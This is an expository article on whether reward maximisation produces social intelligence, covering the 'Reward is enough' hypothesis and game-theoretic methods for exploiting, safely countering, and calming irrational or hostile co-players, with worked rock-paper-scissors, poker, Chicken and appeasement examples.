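# Social intelligence from reward maximisation: learning to deal with irrational and hostile agents

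## The claim that reward is enough for social intelligence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and its goal is to make the total as large as possible. Engineers have trained agents this way to play Go and chess, turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand and cool data centres. Social intelligence is the ability to understand other agents, whether programs, people or animals, and interact with them effectively.

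Silver, Singh and two colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that an agent which maximises one reward in a rich enough world will show most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, including social intelligence. They suggested that this could extend to abilities that are hard to define formally, such as dealing with irrational agents, and gave the example of "pacifying an angry aggressor". The paper offers arguments and illustrations but no experiment on that example, so it leaves open whether reward produces the ability, how much designers must supply besides reward, and which form the ability takes. An agent can calm, deter, avoid, exploit or give in to an aggressor.

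### Agent, environment and reward

Silver and colleagues divide the world into the agent, which is only the part that makes decisions, and the environment, which is everything else, including the agent's body if it has one. At time *t*, the agent receives an observation *Oₜ* and chooses an action, *Aₜ* = α(*Hₜ*), which may depend on its whole history of observations and actions, *Hₜ*. The environment then produces the next observation, *Oₜ₊₁* = ε(*Hₜ*, *Aₜ*, *ηₜ*), where *ηₜ* stands for chance. The reward *Rₜ* is a special numerical observation that measures progress towards the goal at that moment. The environment keeps changing while the agent decides, so a lion can attack an animal that is still deciding whether to run.

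An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has experienced, and reinforcement learning consists of improving that policy. In the Princeton doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) describes the central idea as specifying what the agent should want but not how it should behave.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up. A common choice is the discounted sum *R₁* + γ*R₂* + γ²*R₃* + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's. A reward of 10 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 3.5 now if γ is 0.9, but only about 0.01 if γ is 0.5. The choice of γ matters a good deal when the agent faces an aggressor. Handing over food may end today's attack but encourage another tomorrow, and an agent with a low discount factor will give tomorrow's attack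 little weight.

In this scheme, other agents and any humans who interact with the agent are part of its environment and have no special status. A co-player is any other agent whose behaviour affects the agent's reward, whether it is friendly, indifferent or hostile. Silver and colleagues compare a co-player that adapts to the agent with a jammed door that opens only after several attempts, since in both cases what happens depends on the agent's earlier actions. The comparison is limited because a door does not pursue a reward of its own. They do allow for co-players that are also learning to maximise reward, and expect that dealing with them will require bluffing and hiding information.

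### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, usually models all the players at once. Suppose a squirrel has buried ten nuts under an oak and ten under a pine. Each day it can guard one tree, and each day a thief raids one. Each cell in the table gives the squirrel's payoff and then the thief's, using invented numbers.

| | Thief raids the oak | Thief raids the pine |
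|---|---|---|
| **Squirrel guards the oak** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Squirrel guards the pine** | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most reward given its co-players' policies. If the thief always raids the oak, the squirrel's best response is to guard the oak. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The squirrel can't always guard the same tree in equilibrium, because the thief would raid the other one and the squirrel would then want to move. In the only equilibrium, both pick a tree at random with equal chances, and the squirrel loses five nuts a day on average.

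Now suppose the thief raids the oak on eight days out of ten. A squirrel that keeps to the equilibrium still loses five nuts a day on average, while one that always guards the oak loses two. The second squirrel is exploiting the thief, which means using a co-player's mistakes to earn more than equilibrium play would. This is risky because if the thief notices and switches to the pine for good, the squirrel that always guards the oak loses ten nuts a day, while the one that guards at random still loses only five.

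### The argument of 2021

Silver and colleagues argue for social intelligence in three steps. The first is that an agent in a complex environment needs many different abilities to earn much reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember where they are, and bluff about the locations so that other animals do not steal the nuts. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by an occasional human inspection, has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and encourage young children to make less mess.

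The next premise is that an agent that can anticipate and influence other agents' behaviour can typically earn more reward than one that cannot. The conclusion is that where an environment calls for social intelligence, because it contains animals or humans, "reward maximisation will produce social intelligence".

Much of this claim is close to true by definition. If the policy that earns the most reward includes social skill, then an agent that has found that policy has the skill. It is uncertain whether that policy does include social skill, and whether a learning agent will find it. The claim also does not settle what kind of skill to expect. A robot that charms the children into tidiness and a robot that frightens them out of the kitchen may leave it equally clean, and a reward for cleanliness does not distinguish between them. The paper uses the word "encourage", but the reward does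 not guarantee that the robot will encourage the children rather than frighten them.

The hypothesis would be trivial if designers could choose any reward, because, as Silver and colleagues point out, one can in principle obtain any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. They intend a much stronger claim, that abilities arise as by-products of pursuing some other, practical goal. Their extreme case is an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, they suggest, it might have to understand tides, invent machinery, persuade people to help and found a corporation. An agent that learns to pacify others would therefore be strong evidence for the hypothesis if it learned this because attacks kept interrupting its pebble collecting, but weak evidence if its designers rewarded it for pacifying.

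"Reward is enough" mentions pacifying an angry aggressor when it argues that a single goal may give a broader understanding of each ability, because it can take in features that are hard to formalise. The other two examples in that passage are a conversation about how best to peel a fruit and picking a sharp object out of a pocket. The article's section on social intelligence does not return to the aggressor. The closest example is in the section on language, where an agent may need to find a way to address a rival's new grievance "so as to forestall aggression". That case is somewhat different, since a rival with a grievance may be perfectly rational and willing to settle.

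### Why the authors prefer reward to equilibrium

Silver and colleagues think that maximising one agent's reward can do better than playing one's part in a Nash equilibrium, which is how researchers have often defined social intelligence. Shoham, Powers and Grenager took the same position in an earlier critique. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that equilibrium policies are robust and, in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, secure the best result available against the worst possible opponent. But a reward maximiser can also use the suboptimal behaviour of others, as the squirrel does with the habitual thief. Reward maximisation also has a unique optimal value, whereas a game that is not zero-sum can have several equilibria with different values. When two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge, for example, it is an equilibrium for either one to cross while the other waits,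 and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which outcome to expect.

"Reward is enough" also addresses the worry about robustness. If an agent cannot tell in advance which kind of co-player it will meet, it maximises reward by hedging, with a policy that works tolerably against all of them. The agent therefore learns to be cautious when caution brings more reward in its environment. This works as long as the agent's experience includes the dangerous co-players, because an agent that has met only habitual thieves has no reason to hedge against a clever one.

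The appeal to a unique optimal value is weaker than it looks, because the value is unique for a given environment, and when two agents learn at the same time, each is part of the other's environment. Reinforcement learning researchers still use equilibrium in such cases. Ding writes that with several agents the relevant notion of optimality may be a Nash equilibrium or something like it, depending on how their incentives interact.

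### What the authors do not promise

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent will need (its sample efficiency). They say that how quickly and to what extent abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its inductive biases (the assumptions built into a learner before it has any data). They add that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails.

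"Reward is enough" also concedes that some knowledge has to be there from the start. A new-born gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. This concession matters most with hostile co-players, because trial and error is a poor method when the first error is fatal. The paper suggests that evolution supplies the missing knowledge in animals and that designers supply it in artificial agents. When designers supply it, it is hard to tell how much of an agent's ability comes from reward.

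Lecture slides from McGill University on the article, also titled *Reward is Enough*, present its argument as a "thought experiment". According to the slides, the natural world is a rich enough environment, but most environments used in reinforcement learning research are not. An agent's failure to learn social skills in a simple game is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis harder to test.

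### Three claims in one

"Reward is enough" combines three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The explanatory claim is that we can understand social abilities as serving to maximise reward. It applies to squirrels and people as well as machines, and it can be true even if nobody ever builds a social machine. *Reward is enough for social learning* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) defends a version of it in psychology and discusses an account in which the main strategies people use to learn from others can emerge from reward-based learning. The claim risks being empty, because with enough ingenuity one can find a reward that fits almost any behaviour. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) makes this complaint, dismissing the hypothesis as too vague to mean much. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) denies outright that reward maximisation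 suffices to explain social intelligence.

The constructive claim is that agents that learn from reward will acquire social abilities in practice. Silver and colleagues call this a conjecture and separate it from their main hypothesis, which does not cover how to build an agent. Only results from trained agents can support the conjecture, and those results include how much training and built-in help the agents needed.

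According to the formalisation claim, a single goal captures what specialised definitions miss. Computer Go supports this. Researchers used to treat openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end, and it learned all of these skills together, along with others that nobody had satisfactorily formalised, such as balancing influence against territory. This is good evidence about Go, but it carries over poorly to dealing with angry aggressors, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and because Go is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, every gain for one side is a loss for the other, so neither side can make peace by offering something that leaves both better off.

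### Irrational and hostile are different problems

Here, an irrational agent is a co-player whose behaviour does not maximise its own reward, whether through error, bias, habit or emotion. An aggressor is a co-player that imposes losses on the agent. Neither implies the other. The thief that raids at random is hostile but rational, while the thief that keeps going to the oak when the squirrel is always there is both hostile and irrational. It could take five times as many nuts by going to the pine. The children in the kitchen, who spill things without gaining anything, are closer to being irrational but harmless.

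These co-players call for different skills. A rational aggressor responds to incentives, so an agent can influence it by punishing attacks or rewarding peace, provided the agent can work out what the aggressor wants. The agent can also appease the aggressor by giving it something it wants, but the aggressor may well learn from this that attacks are rewarded. A harmless blunderer does not attack, so the agent has to predict its mistakes, and can then either help it or exploit it. A reward maximiser will exploit it if doing so earns more reward than helping.

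Silver and colleagues' angry aggressor is the hardest of these cases because it is both hostile and irrational. Threats may fail against someone too angry to consider the consequences. But anger can pass, which gives the agent options it would not have with a calm thief. An experiment in which an agent beats a clumsy opponent at a game therefore tests only how it deals with irrationality, while one on bargaining with a shrewd rival tests only how it deals with hostility.

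### From 2021 to the "era of experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the four authors, took the programme further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay written as a book chapter. They argue that AI systems have learned too much from human data and should now learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, over months or years instead of in short conversations. Their main complaint about reward is that language models typically learn from judge rewards, in which a person or another model rates how good an answer looks. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards that measure consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it instead of rating the recipe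 beforehand as an expert.

A footnote to the essay restates the 2021 hypothesis and adds that it may include environments with human interaction and rewards based on human feedback. This extends the hypothesis to language models but makes it somewhat less precise, because human feedback can add a great deal of human social knowledge to the reward.

Silver and Sutton also accept that pursuing one fixed signal does not seem to give users an AI that they can steer. They sketch a remedy in which a neural network computes the reward from many signals, according to the user's goal, and the user's expressed satisfaction adjusts that network over time. They note that this can still be described as maximising a single reward, but it is more complex than the example of a squirrel driven by hunger.

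The essay's closest parallel to the 2021 example of the angry aggressor is in its discussion of safety. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that learns from experience could recognise when its behaviour is causing people concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change that behaviour. They give no experimental evidence for this, and the situation is easier than the 2021 example because the agent itself causes the trouble and can remove it by stopping. They acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that correcting a reward by trial and error does not guarantee perfect alignment.

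Both men now run companies built on these ideas. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world for as long as it operates. Silver leads Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up valued at $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company intends to build superintelligence with the methods that produced DeepMind's game-playing programs.

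## Theory of play against irrational agents

Silver and colleagues prefer reward maximisation to equilibrium partly because it can exploit a co-player's mistakes. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple enough game to check this by hand. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each throw with probability one third and average a score of 0.

### Equilibrium players in tournaments

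Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) argue in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that someone who simply plays the equilibrium strategy in a rock-paper-scissors tournament would not win. They cite the October 2005 championship in Toronto, where Andrew Bergel beat 494 other entrants and attributed the victory to reading competitors' minds.

The anecdote is weak evidence, because the matches were short and somebody would have won even if all 495 had thrown at random. A contest between computer programs is stronger evidence. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, ran a tournament among the entrants of the first international programming competition for the game, of which 24 tried to predict their opponents and one threw at random. Each pair played 1,000 games, and over 50 repetitions of the tournament the random program came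 20th of 25. On average a random player breaks even with everyone, so it gained nothing against the weak programs, while the better predictors beat them.

In a repeated game, a policy can make each move depend on all the play so far, so there are too many policies for any player to consider them all. Shoham and colleagues still see a use for equilibrium, which they expect to be a better guide when the game is simple and the players repeat it many times. They think two computer programs that played rock-paper-scissors for long enough would tend towards equilibrium.

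Suppose a co-player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this co-player, the equilibrium policy earns 0 a round on average, while always throwing paper earns 0.25, because it wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. But a co-player who noticed could switch to scissors and take 1 from the agent every round. The agent can compromise by throwing paper with probability 0.2 and playing the equilibrium policy otherwise. It then earns an average of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 a round against the original co-player, and no co-player can make it lose more than 0.2 a round on average.

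### What it is worth to identify the co-player

Suppose that half of all co-players are rock-lovers and the other half favour scissors in the same proportions. An agent that cannot tell them apart faces, on average, rock with probability 0.375, paper with 0.25 and scissors with 0.375. Its best policy is to throw rock, which earns 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125 a round. If it knew each co-player's type, it would throw paper against the rock-lovers and rock against the others, and earn 0.25 a round from both. Knowing the types would therefore add 0.125 a round, half of the 0.25 available. Throwing rock is an example of the hedging that Silver and colleagues expect from a reward maximiser, since it breaks even against rock-lovers and earns 0.25 a round against the others.

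In a repeated game, the agent can recover some of the difference by watching the co-player's moves. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, each rock doubles the odds that the co-player is a rock-lover, each scissors halves them, and each paper leaves them unchanged. After one rock the odds are 2 to 1, and paper and rock are equally good replies. After two rocks the odds are 4 to 1, and paper earns 0.15 a round against 0.05 for rock. The calculation is easy only because the agent knows there are exactly two types. With arbitrary co-players, there are limits to what any agent can learn.

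A simpler method, fictitious play, dates from 1951. The agent assumes that its co-player has fixed habits, so it counts past throws and plays the best response to their frequencies. Shoham and colleagues give the example of a co-player who has thrown rock, scissors, paper, rock and paper. The agent then assigns probabilities of 0.4 to rock, 0.4 to paper and 0.2 to scissors, and its best response is paper.

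Counting a co-player's actions can miss an obvious weakness. A co-player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each action one third of the time, just as an equilibrium player would. Yet an agent that predicted the co-player correctly could win every round, as *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) points out. Fictitious play also makes the agent predictable. McCracken and Bowling note that a co-player who knows the agent uses it can work out the agent's next action and beat it.

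### Two models of error

An agent can also start from a theory of how co-players go wrong. The two standard ones are quantal response and level-k reasoning.

In the quantal response model, a co-player is more likely to choose an action the more it stands to earn from it:

*P*(*a*) = exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ*ᵦ* exp(λ*u*(*b*))

Here *u*(*a*) is the average payoff that the co-player expects from action *a*, the sum runs over all its actions *b*, and λ is a precision parameter. When λ is 0, every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the co-player approaches a best response. For any positive λ, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Against an agent that always throws paper, for example, scissors is worth 1, paper 0 and rock −1. A co-player with λ = 1 throws scissors 67% of the time, paper 24% and rock 9%, while one with λ = 3 throws scissors about 95% of the time. If every player chooses by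 this formula and correctly anticipates the others' probabilities, they are in a quantal response equilibrium.

The formula does not cover every kind of mistake. For example, it cannot model a player who favours rock against an equilibrium opponent. All three throws then have an expected payoff of 0, so the formula gives each a probability of one third, whatever the value of λ.

Level-k reasoning can start from such a habit. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else, and a player at level *k* best responds to a player at level *k* − 1:

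π*ₖ* ∈ BR(π*ₖ*₋₁)

If level 0 favours rock, then level 1 throws paper, level 2 throws scissors and level 3 throws rock. The right reply to a level-*k* player is to reason at level *k* + 1, but reasoning at a higher level can lose. An agent that mistakes a level-1 player for a level-2 player will throw rock and lose to paper.

*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) reports two experiments with games in which players take turns. Experts took advantage of inexperienced opponents who were poor at backward induction, which means working back from the end of a game to the best move now. They did so whether Rampal told them about the inexperience or they had to infer it from earlier play. A model in which players look only a limited distance ahead, and are unsure how far their opponents look, fitted the data better than level-k or quantal response did.

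### Limiting the cost of a wrong model

Much of the theory is about limiting how much an agent loses when its model of a co-player is wrong. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value *v* is the average payoff that equilibrium play secures. A policy's exploitability is how far below *v* a best-responding co-player can push its average payoff. McCracken and Bowling call a policy π ε-safe if its average payoff *u*(π, *a*) is at least *v* − ε for every action *a* the co-player might take. Their agent chooses the ε-safe policy that does best against its model of the co-player.

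With ε = 0.2, the best policy against the rock-lover moves 0.2 of probability from scissors to paper and leaves rock at one third. It earns 0.10 a round, twice as much as the simple compromise of mixing in some paper, for the same maximum loss of 0.2. It earns more because it also risks an average loss against paper, while the mixture risks one only against scissors.

Finding the best ε-safe policy directly takes too much computation in games of any size. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way round this, the restricted Nash response. The agent imagines a modified game in which the co-player has to follow the model σ with probability *p* and can do whatever it likes, τ, the rest of the time. The agent then solves that game:

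π\* = argmax*_π* min*_τ* [ *p* · *u*(π, σ) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(π, τ) ]

Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any *p* above 0, the resulting strategy is the best ε-safe response to the model for some ε. The strategy is part of an equilibrium of the modified game, so existing equilibrium algorithms can find it. The table gives the solution for the rock-lover.

| Weight on the model, *p* | Rock, paper, scissors | Average against the rock-lover | Worst average |
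|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Below two thirds, the free part of the co-player's policy can fully cancel the habit, so the agent has no reason to leave the equilibrium. In the middle row, the agent gets two thirds of the available gain while taking one third of the risk.

Johanson and colleagues tested the idea in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They first computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs, typically after watching each program play 5 million hands. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who folds every hand loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost to every other program, including another weak one that won 701 from it. An approximate equilibrium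 policy lost to none of the seven, but won only 93 from A60. Restricted Nash responses were a useful compromise between the two, because giving up a little of the winnings against the intended co-player greatly reduced what others could win from the agent.

### Risking only what the co-player has given away

A restricted response still leaves someone to decide how much to risk. McCracken and Bowling let the agent's results decide. After each round *t*, the agent updates its allowance:

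ε*ₜ₊₁* = ε*ₜ* + *f*(*t* + 1) + *u*(π*ₜ*, *aₜ*) − *v*

The allowance rises when the agent's policy does well against the co-player's action and falls when it does badly. The term *f* allows a little extra risk each round. McCracken and Bowling set it to β/*t*, where β is the most the agent can lose in one round relative to *v*. Over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, these extra amounts add up to about 7.5 points, the most the agent can expect to lose in total. Of the 24 tournament programs, 15 scored significantly higher with this safeguard and none scored significantly lower.

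The average loss per round shrinks towards zero only as the game goes on for ever. In 2011 Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that no algorithm could exploit a co-player without putting the value of the game at risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, then disproved their own conjecture. As Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe it, the method does without the extra permission. The agent starts with a budget *k* of 0 and updates it by

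*kₜ₊₁* = *kₜ* + *u*(π*ₜ*, τ*ₜ*) − *v*

where τ*ₜ* is the most damaging policy that is consistent with what the agent saw the co-player do. In the version called "risk what you've won in expectation", the agent always plays the best *kₜ*-safe response to its model. The budget never falls below 0, so the agent can expect to average at least *v* over a match of any length, whoever it is playing.

The budget can start to grow only if the co-player makes a gift, meaning that it plays something other than a best response to some equilibrium policy. Rock-paper-scissors contains no gifts. Every throw earns 0 on average against an equilibrium player, so a co-player who favours rock loses nothing by it, the budget stays at 0 and the agent has to keep playing the equilibrium. Suppose instead that a player who throws too late forfeits a point. Then one late throw adds 1 to the budget, and the agent can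 risk throwing paper with certainty in the next round. Safe exploitation therefore depends on the kind of mistake the co-player makes, and even a very obvious habit may not allow it.

In large games nobody can compute an exact equilibrium, so Jeary and Turrini replace *v* with the worst-case payoff of whatever policy the agent starts from. They tested the resulting method in 1,000-hand matches of a six-card poker game in which the first player loses 0.061 a hand in equilibrium. Playing first against a co-player who acted at random, the agent earned 0.270 a hand when it risked its winnings and 0.141 when it kept to an equilibrium computed for the full game. Against a co-player who acted at random for 100 hands and then played a perfect best response for 900, it lost 0.035 a hand when it risked its winnings and 0.041 when it kept to the equilibrium.

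### Confidence-scheduled responses

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines restricted responses with a statistical test and a final check. The agent starts by playing the equilibrium and groups the co-player's decisions into pools of similar situations. For each action in a pool, it keeps a confidence interval on its frequency that remains valid however often the agent checks it. It treats a frequency as a mistake only when the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency, and even then it assumes the smallest deviation that fits the interval. It then computes restricted responses for increasing values of *p*. Before playing one, it calculates exactly how much a perfect adversary could win against that response, relative to the value of the game. This amount, *Bₜ*, must be within a budget, ε*ₘₐₓ*, that the user sets.

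The guarantee is that at every hand *t*, whatever policy σ*ₜ* the co-player uses,

*u*(π*ₜ*, σ*ₜ*) ≥ *v* − *Bₜ* ≥ *v* − ε*ₘₐₓ*

This guarantee holds even if the agent's model is wrong, and even if the co-player knows the agent's policy and adapts to it. It covers expected payoffs, so bad cards can still make the actual result worse, and any error in the computed value of the game adds to the possible loss. It is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee in that the agent may lose up to ε*ₘₐₓ* on every hand, but the agent does not have to wait for gifts.

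Li and Huang's main test used 24 flawed co-players in Leduc hold'em, another small poker game, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. The agent ended up earning 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play, 18% of the 1.169 it could have earned with perfect knowledge of its co-players. An agent that half the time played a full best response to the same kind of model earned slightly more, 0.227, but a perfect adversary could have taken 2.04 chips a hand from it. The main limit on the cautious agent was a lack of evidence. Of 12 co-players whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, it began to exploit one in matches of 800 hands and seven in matches of 5,000.

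These figures fit Ganzfried's (2025) judgement in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that such modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. They are also relevant to how much a designer has to supply besides reward. Li and Huang's agent did not learn its caution from reward, since it starts with the complete rules and payoffs, an equilibrium and a budget that someone else chose.

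### Co-players that do harm at their own cost

In a zero-sum game, a co-player that hurts the agent helps itself by the same amount, so spite and self-interest look alike. An angry aggressor may be willing to lose something in order to do harm. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, allows for this by assuming that the co-player is malicious with probability ε and rational otherwise. Its policy is

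σ = ετ + (1 − ε)ρ

where τ minimises the agent's payoff, ρ maximises the co-player's own, and the agent best responds to the mixture σ. When ε is 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. When ε is 1 the agent plays its maximin policy, the one with the best worst case. Ganzfried proved that a safe equilibrium exists for every ε, though computing one is in general at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

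His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and averages −0.1. An agent can keep to this policy if it thinks the chance that the other driver is malicious is no more than 0.1. Above 0.1, it should always swerve. A rational co-player will then always drive straight on, just as a malicious one would, and the agent's average falls to −1. In this game, an agent facing even a modest risk of irrational hostility maximises its reward by always giving in, which gives a rational driver a reason to appear irrational.

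With more options, the safe equilibrium policy changes more gradually with ε. In Ganzfried's game where a defender guards one of three targets, the equilibrium policy guards them with probabilities of 31%, 47% and 22%, and the maximin policy with 61%, 1% and 37%. For ε between 0.314 and 0.569, a safe equilibrium policy differs from both, guarding the targets with probabilities of 44%, 37% and 19%.

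Ganzfried adds that a co-player may seem "irrational" only because it values the targets differently from how the agent supposes. The model is therefore more widely useful, but it is also rather pessimistic because it treats every departure from the expected behaviour as if it were aimed at the agent. It also doesn't specify how to find ε, which the agent has to get from experience or from its designer.

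### Groups with irrational members

In larger groups, it may be possible to choose policies that a few irrational members cannot disrupt. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern developed this idea for computer networks in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. A set of policies is (*k*, *t*)-robust if no group of up to *t* members can lower anyone else's payoff, and no group of up to *k* members can gain by deviating together, even with the help of up to *t* others. An ordinary Nash equilibrium guarantees only (1, 0)-robustness.

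The slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* use a game to show how little a Nash equilibrium guarantees. Every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two each get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. But two players can gain by switching together, and one irrational player who switches alone leaves everyone with nothing.

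Abraham and colleagues proved that secret sharing has equilibria that resist coalitions, as long as each member would rather learn the secret than not. In secret sharing, members hold pieces of a secret and have to combine them to read it. Most games have no equilibrium that resists coalitions of two or more. The conditions are also hard to meet in practice, because no set of policies is (*k*, *t*)-robust if messages are necessary, sending them lowers the sender's payoff, and any member may crash.

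Where robustness is possible, nobody has to identify, predict or calm the irrational members. That robustness comes mostly from how the rules of the interaction were designed, but an agent that meets an aggressor in the street cannot choose the rules.

### Feigned weakness and games that are not zero-sum

A co-player may lose on purpose to invite exploitation, and then punish it. Until the punishment begins, such a hustler can behave exactly like a player who is really weak, so no method that relies on observed behaviour can always tell them apart. The theory can only limit the damage. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, a hustler can expect to win back no more than it has already given away. Li and Huang tested their agent against a co-player that showed a strong weakness and then switched to a best response once the agent had begun to exploit it. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand overall,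 while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. If the weakness is real, limits like these reduce the agent's winnings because it exploits the weakness less. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) criticises most earlier methods for achieving either safety or robust exploitation but not both.

Most of these guarantees also require a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium policy is sure to secure its value against every co-player only in such games. In Chicken, an agent that follows the equilibrium policy of swerving with probability 0.9 has an expected payoff of −0.1 against a co-player who does the same, but −1.9 against one who never swerves. It can guarantee itself −1 by always swerving, but that is a poor standard of safety. Damer and Gini propose a method for two-player games, including those that are not zero-sum. Given the agent's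 confidence in its prediction and its tolerance for risk, the method searches for a policy that does reasonably well against the prediction, against a best-responding co-player and in the worst case.

Outside zero-sum games, an agent may also want to change its co-player's behaviour. Shoham and colleagues describe a game in which a player does better in the long run by repeating an action that yields a lower reward in each round than another action would, because the co-player learns a response that benefits them both. Fictitious play and restricted responses only predict and exploit the co-player's habits, so they don't account for actions meant to make an aggressor less aggressive.

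## Theory of calming or deterring a hostile agent

An agent that can change how often a co-player attacks has more to work out than one that can only predict the attacks. It may gain by accepting a loss now to make the co-player calmer later. Whether it gains overall depends on the size of that loss, how well calming works, how much the agent discounts future rewards, and what the co-player learns from the agent's attempts to calm it.

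### An aggressor with two moods

Suppose that a co-player is either calm or angry and that the agent can see which. At each step with a calm co-player, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the co-player then becomes angry with probability 0.1. If the agent ignores an angry co-player, it receives a reward of −2, and the co-player calms down by the next step with probability 0.1. Soothing the co-player instead gives a reward of −3 and raises that probability to 0.6. The numbers are invented, and soothing could stand for an apology, a patient conversation or a gift of food.

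Let *V* be the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from a given starting point. With a discount factor of γ,

*V*(calm) = 1 + γ[0.9 *V*(calm) + 0.1 *V*(angry)]

*V*(angry) = −2 + γ[0.1 *V*(calm) + 0.9 *V*(angry)] if the agent ignores anger

*V*(angry) = −3 + γ[0.6 *V*(calm) + 0.4 *V*(angry)] if the agent soothes it

Soothing costs 1 more than ignoring does, and it adds 0.5 to the probability that the next step is calm. It therefore pays when

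0.5γ[*V*(calm) − *V*(angry)] > 1

For an agent that always ignores anger, subtracting the second equation from the first gives a difference of 3/(1 − 0.8γ) between the two values. Soothing therefore earns more reward than ignoring the anger if the discount factor γ is above 1/2.3, or about 0.435.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a co-player that starts calm, soothing is worth 5.07 and ignoring is worth 0.36. In the long run, the co-player is angry for one step in seven if the agent soothes it and for half of all steps if the agent does not.

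In this model, soothing is a by-product of pursuing another reward, as Silver and colleagues' hypothesis requires. But the model supplies the agent with a soothing action that works 60% of the time. Most of the skill in calming a real aggressor is finding such an action, and the equations don't cover how an agent would learn one.

### When soothing teaches aggression

So far, the co-player has become angry at random. Now suppose that its anger also depends on the agent's habits, so that it gets angry more often when it can count on being soothed, which is the danger of appeasement. The table gives the values at a discount factor of 0.9.

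| Agent's policy | Probability of an outbreak | Value starting calm | Value starting angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore anger | 0.1 | 0.36 | −10.36 |
| Soothe anger | 0.1 | 5.07 | −0.41 |
| Soothe anger | 0.3 | −1.87 | −6.26 |

An agent that starts calm does better with a reputation for ignoring anger than with a habit of soothing it if the habit raises the outbreak rate above about 0.226. At a rate of 0.3, the reputation is worth 0.36 to the agent and the habit is worth −1.87.

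Once anger has broken out, however, soothing is better (−6.26 against −10.36), even though the agent will have a reputation for soothing from then on. A tougher reputation makes calm spells last longer, but an agent in the middle of a quarrel has to get through it before it can benefit. An agent facing an angry co-player would also prefer to ignore the anger only if soothing raised the outbreak rate above about 0.51.

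The agent therefore has a commitment problem. While the aggressor is calm, the agent's best plan is to ignore any later anger, but it will not want to follow that plan once the aggressor is angry. An aggressor that can foresee this will treat the agent as a soother from the start. The agent then gets −1.87, although a policy worth 0.36 was available.

The agent could solve the problem by making soothing less rewarding for itself, for example by arranging to forfeit 4.1 the first time it soothes. Soothing an angry co-player would then be worth slightly less than −10.36, so the agent would ignore the anger, and an aggressor that knew about the arrangement would expect it to. The agent would benefit from this arrangement without ever losing the 4.1.

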